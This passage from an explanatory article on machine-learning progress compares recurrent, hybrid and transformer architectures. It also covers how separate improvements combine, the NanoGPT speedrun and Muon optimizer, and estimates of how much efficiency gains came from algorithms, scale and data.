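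Allen-Zhu then added Canon layers to all four designs. A Canon layer adds to each token a learned weighted sum of its own numbers and those of the three tokens before it. These layers increase the number of weights by less than 0.2%. GDN2 beat the simpler GLA5 at every size without Canon layers, but with them the two came within 0.3 points of each other on the standard benchmarks, and their loss curves nearly coincided. Much of the benefit of Gated DeltaNet's more elaborate update therefore seems to have come from mixing neighbouring tokens, which a far simpler component can also do.

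With Canon layers, the 8-billion-weight transformer also needed about 30% less text to reach a given score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In earlier experiments with 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the gain had been too small to distinguish from noise. Some architectures may therefore appear to tie only because the experiment was too small to separate them.

### Hybrids

Hybrids may do better than tie. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its layers with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens. In a smaller, more tightly controlled study, they trained transformers, hybrids and pure Gated DeltaNet models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion weights, with five amounts of data for each. They fitted the results with

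L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The exponents α and β determine how quickly loss falls as models and data grow, while A and B set how much is needed at a given scale. The three architectures had statistically indistinguishable exponents. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Considered alone, that difference lets the hybrid match the transformer's data term with a little over 40% less data.

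So an architecture can be considerably more efficient and still improve with scale at about the same rate. The size of this advantage is uncertain. At a budget of 10²² operations, the fit predicts a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. In Olmo 3, the layers that Gated DeltaNet replaced used sliding-window attention, so the comparison doesn't show that Gated DeltaNet is better than full attention in those layers.

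*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared six hybrids with a baseline that used full attention in every layer, at sizes up to about 0.5 billion weights. Three of the hybrids used sliding windows of different lengths, and three used recurrent layers. All seven loss curves nearly overlapped. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) found that a hybrid performed about as well as a transformer in experiments with up to 2 billion weights. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that in image models, loss falls with size in much the same way for linear and standard attention.

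### Recall, long inputs and memory

Architectures differ most clearly in how well they recall information from the input. A model whose only memory has a fixed size can't exactly copy a text that is too long for that memory to hold. Allen-Zhu found that such models have trouble with much shorter texts. In his test, a model reads five sentences, each giving a person's year of birth, with unrelated Wikipedia text between them. It must then repeat the first person's birth year. Guessing among the five years would be right 20% of the time.

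With no unrelated text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of unrelated text, the transformers stayed at 99.5% or above, while the linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, both 8-billion-weight transformers scored above 97%, and the best linear model of that size scored 68%. GDN2 with Canon layers beat the corresponding transformer on standard benchmarks, 67.9 to 67.1, but answered the birth-year question correctly 68.2% of the time, compared with the transformer's 98.2%.

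Lack of space is probably not the cause. Each layer's memory in the 8-billion-weight linear models holds about a million numbers, far more than five names and dates require. The question comes last, so a linear model has to learn to preserve the dates while other text passes through its memory, whereas a transformer keeps every token by default. The linear models improved with size, and Allen-Zhu doesn't rule out that much longer training would close the gap at these lengths.

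A popular test does not detect this weakness. In it, the model must find one odd sentence, such as a statement about a "magic number", in a long text. With about 500 tokens of text, all 24 of Allen-Zhu's configurations trained on 1 trillion tokens scored at least 99.4%. The odd sentence stands out, so a linear model can easily identify it as something to keep.

Hybrids recover most of this ability because they retain some attention. Qiao and colleagues limited different parts of their trained hybrids to about the last 2,000 tokens. Restricting the recurrent or sliding-window layers had little effect on predictions that depend on distant text, but restricting the full-attention layers made those predictions much worse. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that linear attention still contributes to retrieval by helping to build the query that full attention uses for the lookup.

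On RULER, a set of tests with long inputs, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3, when Merrill and colleagues extended both models to longer inputs in the same way. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher, 95.8 to 92.8. The hybrid's lead at long lengths is again over a transformer in which most layers attend only to a limited window of tokens.

Average loss hides such differences because exact recall matters for only some tokens. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared the two Olmo models word by word. The hybrid's loss was 0.038 lower on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 lower on function words such as "the" and "of". Its advantage almost vanished on long sequences that the model could copy from earlier in the text. In constructed tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person or object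 had which property, while the transformer was better at closing brackets.

Architectures with similar scores can also differ greatly in how much memory they need. For an input of 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues calculate that one layer of a common memory-saving form of attention stores 128 megabytes, a sliding-window layer stores 16, and a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about one. A company serving long conversations to many users might therefore choose a hybrid even if it were slightly less accurate.

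### What convergence says about the wider space

One explanation for these similar results is that the training data limit performance. Part of any text is unpredictable, and the resulting error, E in the formula above, is the same for every model trained on that text, so designs that come close to this limit must perform similarly. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that differences between vision architectures shrank with more training data, though it compared how closely the models matched brain activity, not how accurate they were. If the data explain the similar results, good designs may be common, but searching for better ones would bring little improvement.

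The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If the data sets the limit, designs should become more alike as training grows. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, the hybrids' performance on long texts did converge as training continued. But the benefit of Canon layers became visible only with at least ten times as much text, of better quality. The loss of Smith and colleagues' networks was also still falling steadily at their largest training budgets, with no sign of the floor such a limit would produce.

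The competing architectures also have much in common. Allen-Zhu's models differ mainly in how they move information between tokens. They all have residual connections, normalization and feedforward blocks, and all are trained with gradients. He added feedforward blocks to Mamba-2 and halved its depth to fit this design. Hybrids share even more, since they all contain full attention, and Qiao and colleagues attribute the convergence on long texts to it. The vision results are a partial exception, because NFNet has no normalization and controls the size of its gradients in another way.

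If the common parts account for most of the performance, convergence shows that many different components work in one slot of a well-chosen framework, but not how rare such frameworks are. Suppose that one design in a million has a suitable framework and half of those perform well. A researcher who starts from the framework will succeed half the time, while one who draws from the whole space will need about two million attempts. The first researcher's odds apply to improving current AI systems, because the framework is already known.

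The most serious objection is that researchers mainly tune and compare designs that have already done well. Smith and colleagues conclude that computation and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and passes gradients stably through its layers. That definition excludes many failures in advance. NFNet was the last purely convolutional network to set an ImageNet record, and Allen-Zhu selected GLA5 and GDN2 because they had done better than the originals in small tests. A comparison of designs chosen for their success would find similar performance even if thousands of others had failed. Tay and colleagues' results, which include several designs that later fell out of favour, are much less uniform.

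Selection can't fully explain the similar performance, because several different designs had to perform well for researchers to select them. Convolution, attention and recurrent memory are too different to all lie in a single good region of the space. Researchers also improved each of them gradually over years, which suggests that hill-climbing can reach similar performance from different starting points. That inference is weaker because researchers borrowed ideas across architectures. ConvNeXt uses ideas from transformers, and Gated DeltaNet uses the same queries, keys and values as attention.

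To estimate how common good designs are, researchers would have to sample architectures without regard to their past success, tune each one and count the failures. Xie and colleagues came closest to this with their randomly wired networks, but they randomized only the wiring.

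## Whether separate improvements add up

Most improvements that held up in re-tests were small. Hill-climbing can still achieve large gains through small steps, but only if each step still helps when combined with the others.

Since compute-equivalent gains multiply when improvements combine fully, their logarithms add:

log G = log g₁ + log g₂ + … + log gₙ,

where each g is the gain from one improvement alone and G is the gain from all of them together. Ten improvements of 1.2x each would then give 6.2x. If the measured combination falls short, the ratio of its logarithm to the sum on the right gives the share of the gain that survived. In the earlier example of a new optimizer and a new layer, where gains of 2x and 1.5x might give only 2x together, the share would be log 2 / log 3, or 63%.

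Improvements can fail to combine fully for different reasons. The table shows the hours of computation needed to reach a fixed loss for four imaginary pairs of changes, A and B.

| How A and B relate | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Overlapping (both fix the same weakness) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Conflicting (each spoils the other) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 70 |
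| Dependent (each works only with the other) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

A designer can measure each change by adding it alone to the old design or by removing it alone from the new one (ablation), and the two methods can give different estimates of the combined gain. The true combined gain is 2x for both the overlapping pair and the dependent pair. For the overlapping pair, separate additions suggest 4x, while ablations suggest no gain because removing either change alone makes no difference. For the dependent pair, separate additions suggest no gain and ablations suggest 4x.

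### A combination experiment on transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, tests the multiplication rule on real components. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, reverted one component at a time to an older version, and measured how much computation each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The modern choices had these gains:

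- normalizing before each block instead of after it, 1.87x, and using a simpler kind of normalization, 1.09x;
- rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating its query and key, 1.44x;
- the SwiGLU activation, 1.17x;
- the modern learning-rate schedule, less than 1.05x.

These gains multiply to 3.55x. But when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all the changes at once, producing something close to the original 2017 transformer, the modern version was only 1.33x as efficient. They also found that the modern transformer was 7.9x as efficient as an LSTM, while multiplying the separate gains, including the step from the LSTM to the old transformer, predicted 21.7x. On a log scale, the measured gain was about two thirds of the predicted gain (log 7.9 / log 21.7 ≈ 0.67).

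Nearly all the shortfall comes from the transformer's components. The step from the LSTM to the old transformer is worth about 6x in both the prediction and the measurement, which raises the overall surviving share. For the components alone, the share is only 23%.

These shares are quite uncertain, because the 1.33x and 7.9x come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the separate gains come from individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues mention in a footnote that individual runs would give 2.7x for the components and 5.9x for the whole step from the LSTM. If those figures are used throughout, the predicted total falls to about 7.8x and the surviving share rises to 87%. Either way, the combined gain is smaller than the product.

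These were ablations, so if the components had simply overlapped, removing one would have done little damage, and the product would have been too small instead of too large. Gundlach and colleagues compare the result to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because nothing around it fits. In the table above, that is closer to dependence than to overlap. A designer who had added the same components one by one to the 2017 transformer might therefore have found smaller gains at first than the ablations suggest. This is a problem for hill-climbing, which discards any change that doesn't help immediately.

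The re-test by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, includes a small test that points the other way. Selective Attention and QK-Norm together gained less than QK-Norm alone at both model sizes. Both change how attention scores behave, so their effects could plausibly overlap. At the smaller size, though, the combined gain fell short of the sum of their separate gains by only about twice the standard error.

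### Older combinations: game players and image classifiers

Researchers in other areas had tried combining published improvements years earlier. DeepMind's program DQN learned to play Atari video games with a network that estimates the future reward of each possible action, and others then published many extensions to it. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined six of these extensions in one program and then removed each in turn. Scores are medians over 57 games, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert.

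| Extension | What it does | Score when added to DQN | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | corrects overestimates of future reward | 117% | small, varies by game |
| Prioritized replay | revisits surprising experiences more often | 140%* | large drop |
| Dueling network | estimates situations and actions separately | 151%* | no significant change |
| Distributional learning | predicts a range of outcomes, not an average | 164% | drop late in training |
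| Noisy Nets | adds learned randomness to encourage exploration | 118% | drop overall, gains in some games |
| Multi-step learning | learns from several moves at a time | – | large drop |

\* These versions also included double Q-learning.

Plain DQN scored 79%, and the full combination scored 223%, well above the best single extension. Rainbow also matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames of play, out of a full run of 200 million. So the improvements accumulated, but two of the six added little to the combination. Double Q-learning, the clearest case of overlap, had raised DQN's score by 38 points but hardly mattered in Rainbow. Hessel and colleagues suspect this is because Rainbow limits its reward estimates to between −10 and 10, which already prevents large overestimates.

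Hessel and colleagues picked extensions that address different problems, which probably helped the improvements add up. The ranking may not hold elsewhere either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later work in which the components interacted differently on smaller benchmarks.

*Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) collected about a dozen minor changes for image classifiers, many of which researchers had mentioned only in passing or included only in their source code. Together, these changes raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from the published 75.3% to 79.29%. SE-ResNeXt-50, a newer architecture that uses about the same amount of computation, had reached 78.90% with standard training.

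The table shows the last four changes, added one after another to three networks. The cosine schedule lowers the learning rate smoothly. Label smoothing trains the network to make slightly less confident predictions, mixup trains it on blends of two photographs, and distillation trains it to imitate a larger network.

| Training recipe | ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 77.16% | 77.50% | 71.90% |
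| + cosine schedule | 77.91% | 78.19% | 72.83% |
| + label smoothing | 78.31% | 78.40% | 72.93% |
| + mixup | 79.15% | 78.77% | 73.28% |
| + distillation | 79.29% | 78.34% | 72.51% |

The first three changes helped all three networks. Distillation added 0.36 points to ResNet-50 without mixup but only 0.14 with it, so their gains overlap. Part of mixup's gain may come from longer training, because He and colleagues used 200 epochs with it instead of 120. Distillation lowered accuracy on the other two networks. He and colleagues attribute this to the larger network used for distillation, which was a ResNet and so came from a different family than those two.

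The combination transferred well to one new task and badly to another. When He and colleagues used the improved networks to locate objects in photographs, nearly every added change improved the results. When they used the networks to label every pixel, only the cosine schedule clearly helped. The full set of changes scored 38.4 on that task, higher than the original network's 37.1 but lower than the 39.3 that the cosine schedule had reached without the others.

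### The NanoGPT speedrun

These studies combined four to a dozen changes. A public competition, the NanoGPT speedrun, has combined many more. It began with code that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, released in 2024 to train a small copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. On a machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, training took 45 minutes. Keller Jordan and others then competed to reach the same loss faster. BlinkDL, in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, reproduces the original rules:

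1. Don't change the training or validation data, except for the batch size.
2. Use at most 124 million active weights per token.
3. Reach a loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a large collection of web text.

Entrants may change anything else. Because results vary with the random seed, the later rules in *modded nanogpt* also require entrants to do enough training runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss meets the target.

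This format avoids the weak baselines that made so many optimizer papers misleading, because each entrant has to beat the best recipe found so far. If a new optimizer were ahead only because nobody had tuned the old one properly, someone could set a record by tuning the old one and switching back.

The first records, as *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists them, combined very different kinds of change.

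| Minutes | Main change | Speedup over previous record |
|---|---|---|
| 45.0 | Karpathy's code | – |
| 31.4 | tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | 1.43x |
| 24.9 | Muon optimizer | 1.26x |
| 22.3 | improvements to Muon | 1.12x |
| 15.2 | ReLU², QK-Norm and other changes to the architecture | 1.47x |
| 13.1 | sharing Muon's work among the GPUs | 1.16x |
| 12.0 | newer version of the PyTorch software | 1.09x |
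| 10.8 | separate weights for reading and predicting tokens | 1.11x |
| 8.2 | shortcuts between layers and other changes | 1.32x |
| 7.8 | lower-precision numbers | 1.05x |

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, analysed the whole history in April 2026. By March, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a speedup of about 31x. The average gain was 4.6% per record, but it fell from 21% for the nine improvements in the table to 2.6% for the 67 after them. Some of this decline may be because entrants now submit changes separately that earlier entrants would have combined. Wang (2026) reports a further record of 77.34 seconds in June.

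METR used an AI model to help classify each record by how original the idea was. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known technique, account for about 21x of the 31x. Deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. The classification by origin gives a similar picture:

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
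| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6x | 14% |

Such labels are subjective, but the differences are large. Much of the early progress came from adopting published ideas. Muon was the only new invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records introduced one. By then, there may have been fewer published ideas left that would still help.

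*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (Dial, 2025) describes 16 improvements that cut the record from about three minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds, each saving between half a second and four seconds. Dial came up with most of them, although he didn't work in AI and had been studying language models for only about six months in his spare time. This suggests that, even after a year of competition, small improvements to the existing recipe were still easy to find, including for non-experts.

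### Where Muon came from

Muon, the optimizer that did well in the re-tests described earlier, is the speedrun's best-known product. For each matrix of weights, it starts from an average of recent gradients. This average is also a matrix, which stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and a few directions usually dominate. Muon makes all the stretches roughly equal, so the weights also change in directions where the gradient is weak.

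Calculating this exactly would be too slow, so Muon approximates it by applying a formula five times. Each application changes a stretch s to

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

Suppose a gradient has stretches of 1 and 0.1 in two directions. Five applications of the formula change them to 0.70 and 0.71, which nearly removes the tenfold difference. Jordan and his collaborators chose the numbers in the formula to enlarge small stretches quickly. The results don't settle at exactly 1, but they found by experiment that this made little difference.

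Muon came from a mix of theory and trial and error. According to the project description that BlinkDL reproduces, the idea of using this kind of formula came from a theoretical paper by Bernstein and Newhouse, who had suggested it for the older optimizer Shampoo. Many of the other choices came from experiments in an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10 images. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that the optimizer makes over 30% better use of training data and takes less than 3% more time.

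Contributors then improved Muon in small steps. *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (Srivastava, 2025) describes several that set records, including a more accurate formula, a separate adjustment for noisy parts of the gradient and a batch size that grows during training. After Muon worked on a model with 124 million weights, developers also used it to train much larger models near the frontier, including the Chinese language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

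Muon didn't transfer unchanged, however. Kimi's developers found that with plain Muon some weights grew too large over a long run, so they added weight decay. In the speedrun, ordinary weight decay had done more harm than good, because the runs were too short for the problem to develop. A later variant, which shrinks a weight only when the update isn't already shrinking it, did help there.

### Why the speedrun's gains seem to add up

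At first sight, the speedrun contradicts the combination experiment, since 76 successive improvements multiply to exactly the total speedup. But they have to. Each record's gain is the previous time divided by the new one, so the product is

(45 / 31.4) × (31.4 / 24.9) × … = 45 / 1.43,

with every time in between cancelling out. A change that overlaps completely with earlier ones, or conflicts with them, never sets a record and so never enters the product. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, measured each component separately and then checked the combination. The speedrun can't show how much of an improvement's stand-alone gain survives. It does show that further improvements on top of dozens of earlier ones kept turning up, which is what a hill-climber needs.

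The history also leaves out failures. Dial advises having 20 bad ideas to find a good one, and testing ideas quickly instead of trying to predict whether they will work. If that ratio held throughout, the 76 improvements took about 1,600 attempts, but nobody kept count. At five minutes per attempt, 1,600 runs would occupy one machine for less than a week, though entrants needed repeated runs to separate small gains from noise.

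Hill-climbing in the speedrun includes removing components. One contributor dropped the first feedforward block after an ablation showed that it mattered least, and used part of the time saved for extra training steps. Some earlier gains are therefore no longer part of the current recipe, though they still count toward the 31x.

### One small target

Some of the gains depend on the machine. Dial's model had 64 adjustable numbers that control connections between layers, and changing the count to either 56 or 72 made training noticeably faster. He suspects the reason is how the eight GPUs read memory, which is unrelated to learning. By his rough estimates, six engineering changes of this general kind supplied about a third of the savings he describes. Prime Intellect describes a newer track that excludes such changes by fixing the model and data and counting training steps instead of time.

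Most of the early speedup came instead from training on fewer tokens. When the record stood at 7.8 minutes, the recipe needed 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's code. That is a 5.9-fold reduction in tokens, for a 5.8-fold speedup.

A more serious concern is that contributors have tuned everything for one loss on one data set, using a very small model and runs that now last less than a minute and a half. METR warns that what helps there may differ from what matters in models with more than 100 billion weights, and the speedrun's organizers concede that some of the methods probably won't scale. But some evidence suggests that the methods aren't merely overfitted to the speedrun. QK-Norm and ReLU², which helped set the 15.2-minute record, were also among the promising changes in Zhao and colleagues' much larger models.

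In October 2024, when the speedup at 124 million weights stood at 3.4x to 3.8x, the organizers also tested the whole recipe at 1.5 billion weights. Matching the similarly sized GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, cost $233 with the recipe and $576 with Karpathy's code. The recipe therefore cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, which is roughly 70% of the small model's gain on a logarithmic scale, although the two comparisons use different measures of performance.

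## Where past efficiency gains came from

The speedrun fixes the target loss and limits model size, so it shows only what better design can do at one small scale. Elsewhere, developers improved their designs and enlarged their training runs at the same time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that training computation grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. If that growth produced most of the progress, the success of AI is much weaker evidence of how searchable the design space is.

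### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument for computation is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which holds that general methods able to use ever more computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical models had already beaten systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton explains that researchers plan as if the available computation were constant. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but the benefit levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper.

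The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people still supply the ingenuity, now by designing the network, choosing the training procedure and assembling the data. Convolution, for example, builds in the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks expected that a network that had to learn this itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

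That prediction did not hold for very large image collections. In Smith and colleagues' comparison, vision transformers performed as well as convolutional networks given about the same computation. Brooks's broader objection still holds, because the transformer is also a human design, and Sutton's examples don't show how many designs people had to try before finding one that used more computation well. Two equally general methods could also differ a hundredfold in efficiency, so measurements are needed to settle the dispute.

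### Estimating efficiency from published models

The simplest way to measure efficiency gains is to fix a level of performance and track how much computation it takes to reach it. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that matching AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. But the rate of improvement depends heavily on the level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate that the computation needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed for 88% halved about every three weeks.

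Ho and colleagues avoided choosing a level by fitting one formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling formula that Merrill and colleagues also used, with N weights and D training tokens, and added the assumption that research makes both go further every year:

L = E + A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β.

Here t is the number of years since some starting date, and a and b are the yearly rates of progress. If b is 0.7, one token has the same effect as two tokens a year earlier. Fitting the formula requires only a model's loss on standard text, its publication date, N and D. When a newer model has a lower loss than its size and data explain, the difference counts as progress.

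Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula and estimated that the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months. Extending a rate of about this size from 2014 to 2023 gives between 14 and 15 halvings, or a factor of about 22,000. They call this extrapolation naive, and nothing in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which over nine years gives a gain of between about 190-fold and 17 million-fold. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and data sets, and only 5–40% to better algorithms.

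*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out a deeper problem with the formula, which assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Suppose one laboratory has better methods and needs only 1 billion tokens, while a weaker one needs 10 billion to reach the same loss. Because the formula leaves out the difference in methods, ten times as much data appears to hardly help, and the estimate of β is too low. Too much of the improvement over the years is then attributed to algorithmic progress.

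β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. Based on this difference, Whitfill estimates as a first pass that the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The fit could instead understate progress if laboratories with better methods tend to use more data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 93% or 16.5%, depending on whether a moderate correlation between quality of methods and amount of data was positive or negative.

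Dividing the yearly rate by nine would shrink a 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, because the rate compounds. Experiments have found a larger gain from the switch to transformers alone, so the correction is probably too large. But the objection itself is sound. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

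### Transformers and LSTMs at different scales

An experiment avoids this bias because the experimenter decides which design gets how much computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network. For each kind, they then fitted the best loss L reached with C operations of computation:

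L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α).

The 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain no matter how large the model. The scaling exponent α measures how fast the loss above 1.9 falls as computation grows.

| Design | Scaling exponent α |
|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

To get within 3.4 of the floor, a total loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer. To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The difference in exponents accounts for the change. Solving the formula for C gives (A/(L − 1.9))^(1/α), so moving from 3.4 to 2.5 should multiply the gap by

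(3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067 − 1/0.093) ≈ 3.6,

and 7.9 × 3.6 is about 28. The switch to transformers was therefore a scale-dependent improvement. Its compute-equivalent gain grows roughly as C^0.28, which nearly doubles it with every tenfold increase in computation.

The gains from later refinements grew little with scale. Together, the modern activation, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093, so their gain grew by about 10% with each tenfold increase in scale. Replacing a basic optimizer with AdamW gave a 1.67x gain that hardly changed with scale. Merrill and colleagues' hybrids also fit this pattern, because they needed less data than transformers but had statistically indistinguishable exponents.

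These models were tiny, and a loss of 5.3 means they gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200 on average. An older result suggests that the trend continues some way beyond this scale. The curves imply, when extrapolated to the training runs of 2017, that transformers were about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs. Hernandez and Brown compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 recurrent network on English–French translation and found a 61-fold difference.

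### Dividing computation between weights and data

The other large gain in Gundlach and colleagues' account came from a change in how developers divide computation between model size and training data. Training takes about 6 operations per weight per token, so training a model with N weights on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. The same amount of computation can therefore train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more.

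In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that most of any increase in training computation, C, go toward a larger model, with model size growing as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the computation, the model would be 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the analysis in 2022 with larger models and found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, or 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. It outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and used the same training computation but a quarter of the data.

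Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain by assuming that the 2022 formula for loss is correct and applying it to both rules. For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023, the two rules give the following results.

| | Kaplan rule | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 370 billion |
| Predicted loss | 2.22 | 2.12 |

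With the Chinchilla rule, reaching a loss of 2.22 takes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, a gain of 3.7x. But at 10¹⁹ operations, the same formulas give a gain of about 1%, far too small to notice in an ordinary experiment. Later work traced Kaplan and colleagues' error to their use of small models, a fixed-length warm-up period, and the omission of the weights that represent the vocabulary.

### The reconstruction for 2012 to 2023

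Gundlach and colleagues combined these results and extended the curves to the computation of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the gains divide like this:

| Source | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for

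log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) = 3.11 / 3.53 ≈ 88%.

"Everything else" includes a 2x gain from mixtures of experts, a figure taken from published comparisons. The rest comes from the small refinements. Gundlach and colleagues scaled down the gain from these because the refinements had improved efficiency less when combined than multiplying their separate gains would predict.

The total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which every model had fewer than 30 million weights. At 40 tokens per weight, the largest used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 figure is about 65,000 times that. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they varied the exponents another way, it ranged from 17x to more than 2,000,000x. The two scale-dependent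 changes made up most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the total.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage to the transformer, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better tuning alone moved the LSTM from last place to first in Melis and colleagues' study, so settings not yet found could also narrow its gap with the transformer. It is also unclear how many developers followed the Kaplan rule, so the 3.7x is a calculation of what they could have gained.

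If the reconstruction is roughly right, measurements like those of Ho and colleagues can show steady progress even when nobody is discovering anything. If a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with more computation, the design's efficiency gain would rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stay at 2x relative to an ordinary transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available computation. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the whole gain at only about 20x, which is less than the 32x that hardware gains over ten years if its efficiency doubles every two years.

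The same dependence complicates the dispute between Sutton and Brooks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training computation, release period and developer. Computation explained 80–90% of performance among the best models. Training computation at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while the progress all developers shared was worth a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

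Those figures support Sutton's view for the best models of that period. But nearly all 809 models were transformers, so the analysis can't show what the same computation would have achieved with an older design. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that an older design would have wasted most of it. When an improvement only helps with more computation, there is no unique way to divide the gain between the two.

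Design mattered more for small models. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold over the period. Mertens and colleagues also found that, among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for computation and release date.

### Better data and post-training

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and Ho and colleagues' method can't separate better data from better use of data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because much of the gain came from the data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they filter heavily and add text written by other models. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more than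 they did from 2022 to 2024, citing Muon and bolder changes to architecture.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the efficiency gains from newer data and newer model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe and one public collection of text, then trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different data aren't comparable. The newer data improved efficiency by 12.0x and the newer recipes by 3.7x.

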